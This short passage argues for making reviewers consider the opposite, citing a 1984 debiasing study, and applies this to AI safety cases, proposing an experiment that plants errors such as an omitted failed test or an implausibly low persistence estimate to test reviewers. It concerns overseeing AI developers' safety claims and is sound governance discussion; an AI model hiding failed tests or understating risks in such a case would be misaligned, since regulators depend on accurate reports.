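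Some psychological research supports making people state the other side. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston had students judge research on the death penalty. Students who were told to be fair still favoured studies that agreed with their own views. This bias largely disappeared when students were asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The students were assessing other people's research and had no product to release, so the effect may be weaker in a company with a launch date.

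There is less evidence for AI safety cases. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer, so their paper can't show whether its red-team rules produce more accurate estimates. To test a review process, a developer or regulator could plant ten errors in a realistic safety case, such as an omitted failed test or an implausibly low estimate of persistence, and give copies to several groups of reviewers. Some groups would receive only the argument, and others would also receive the test logs and a list of the authors' doubts. If the first groups found three errors on average and the others found eight, regulators would have a good reason to require the logs and the list.
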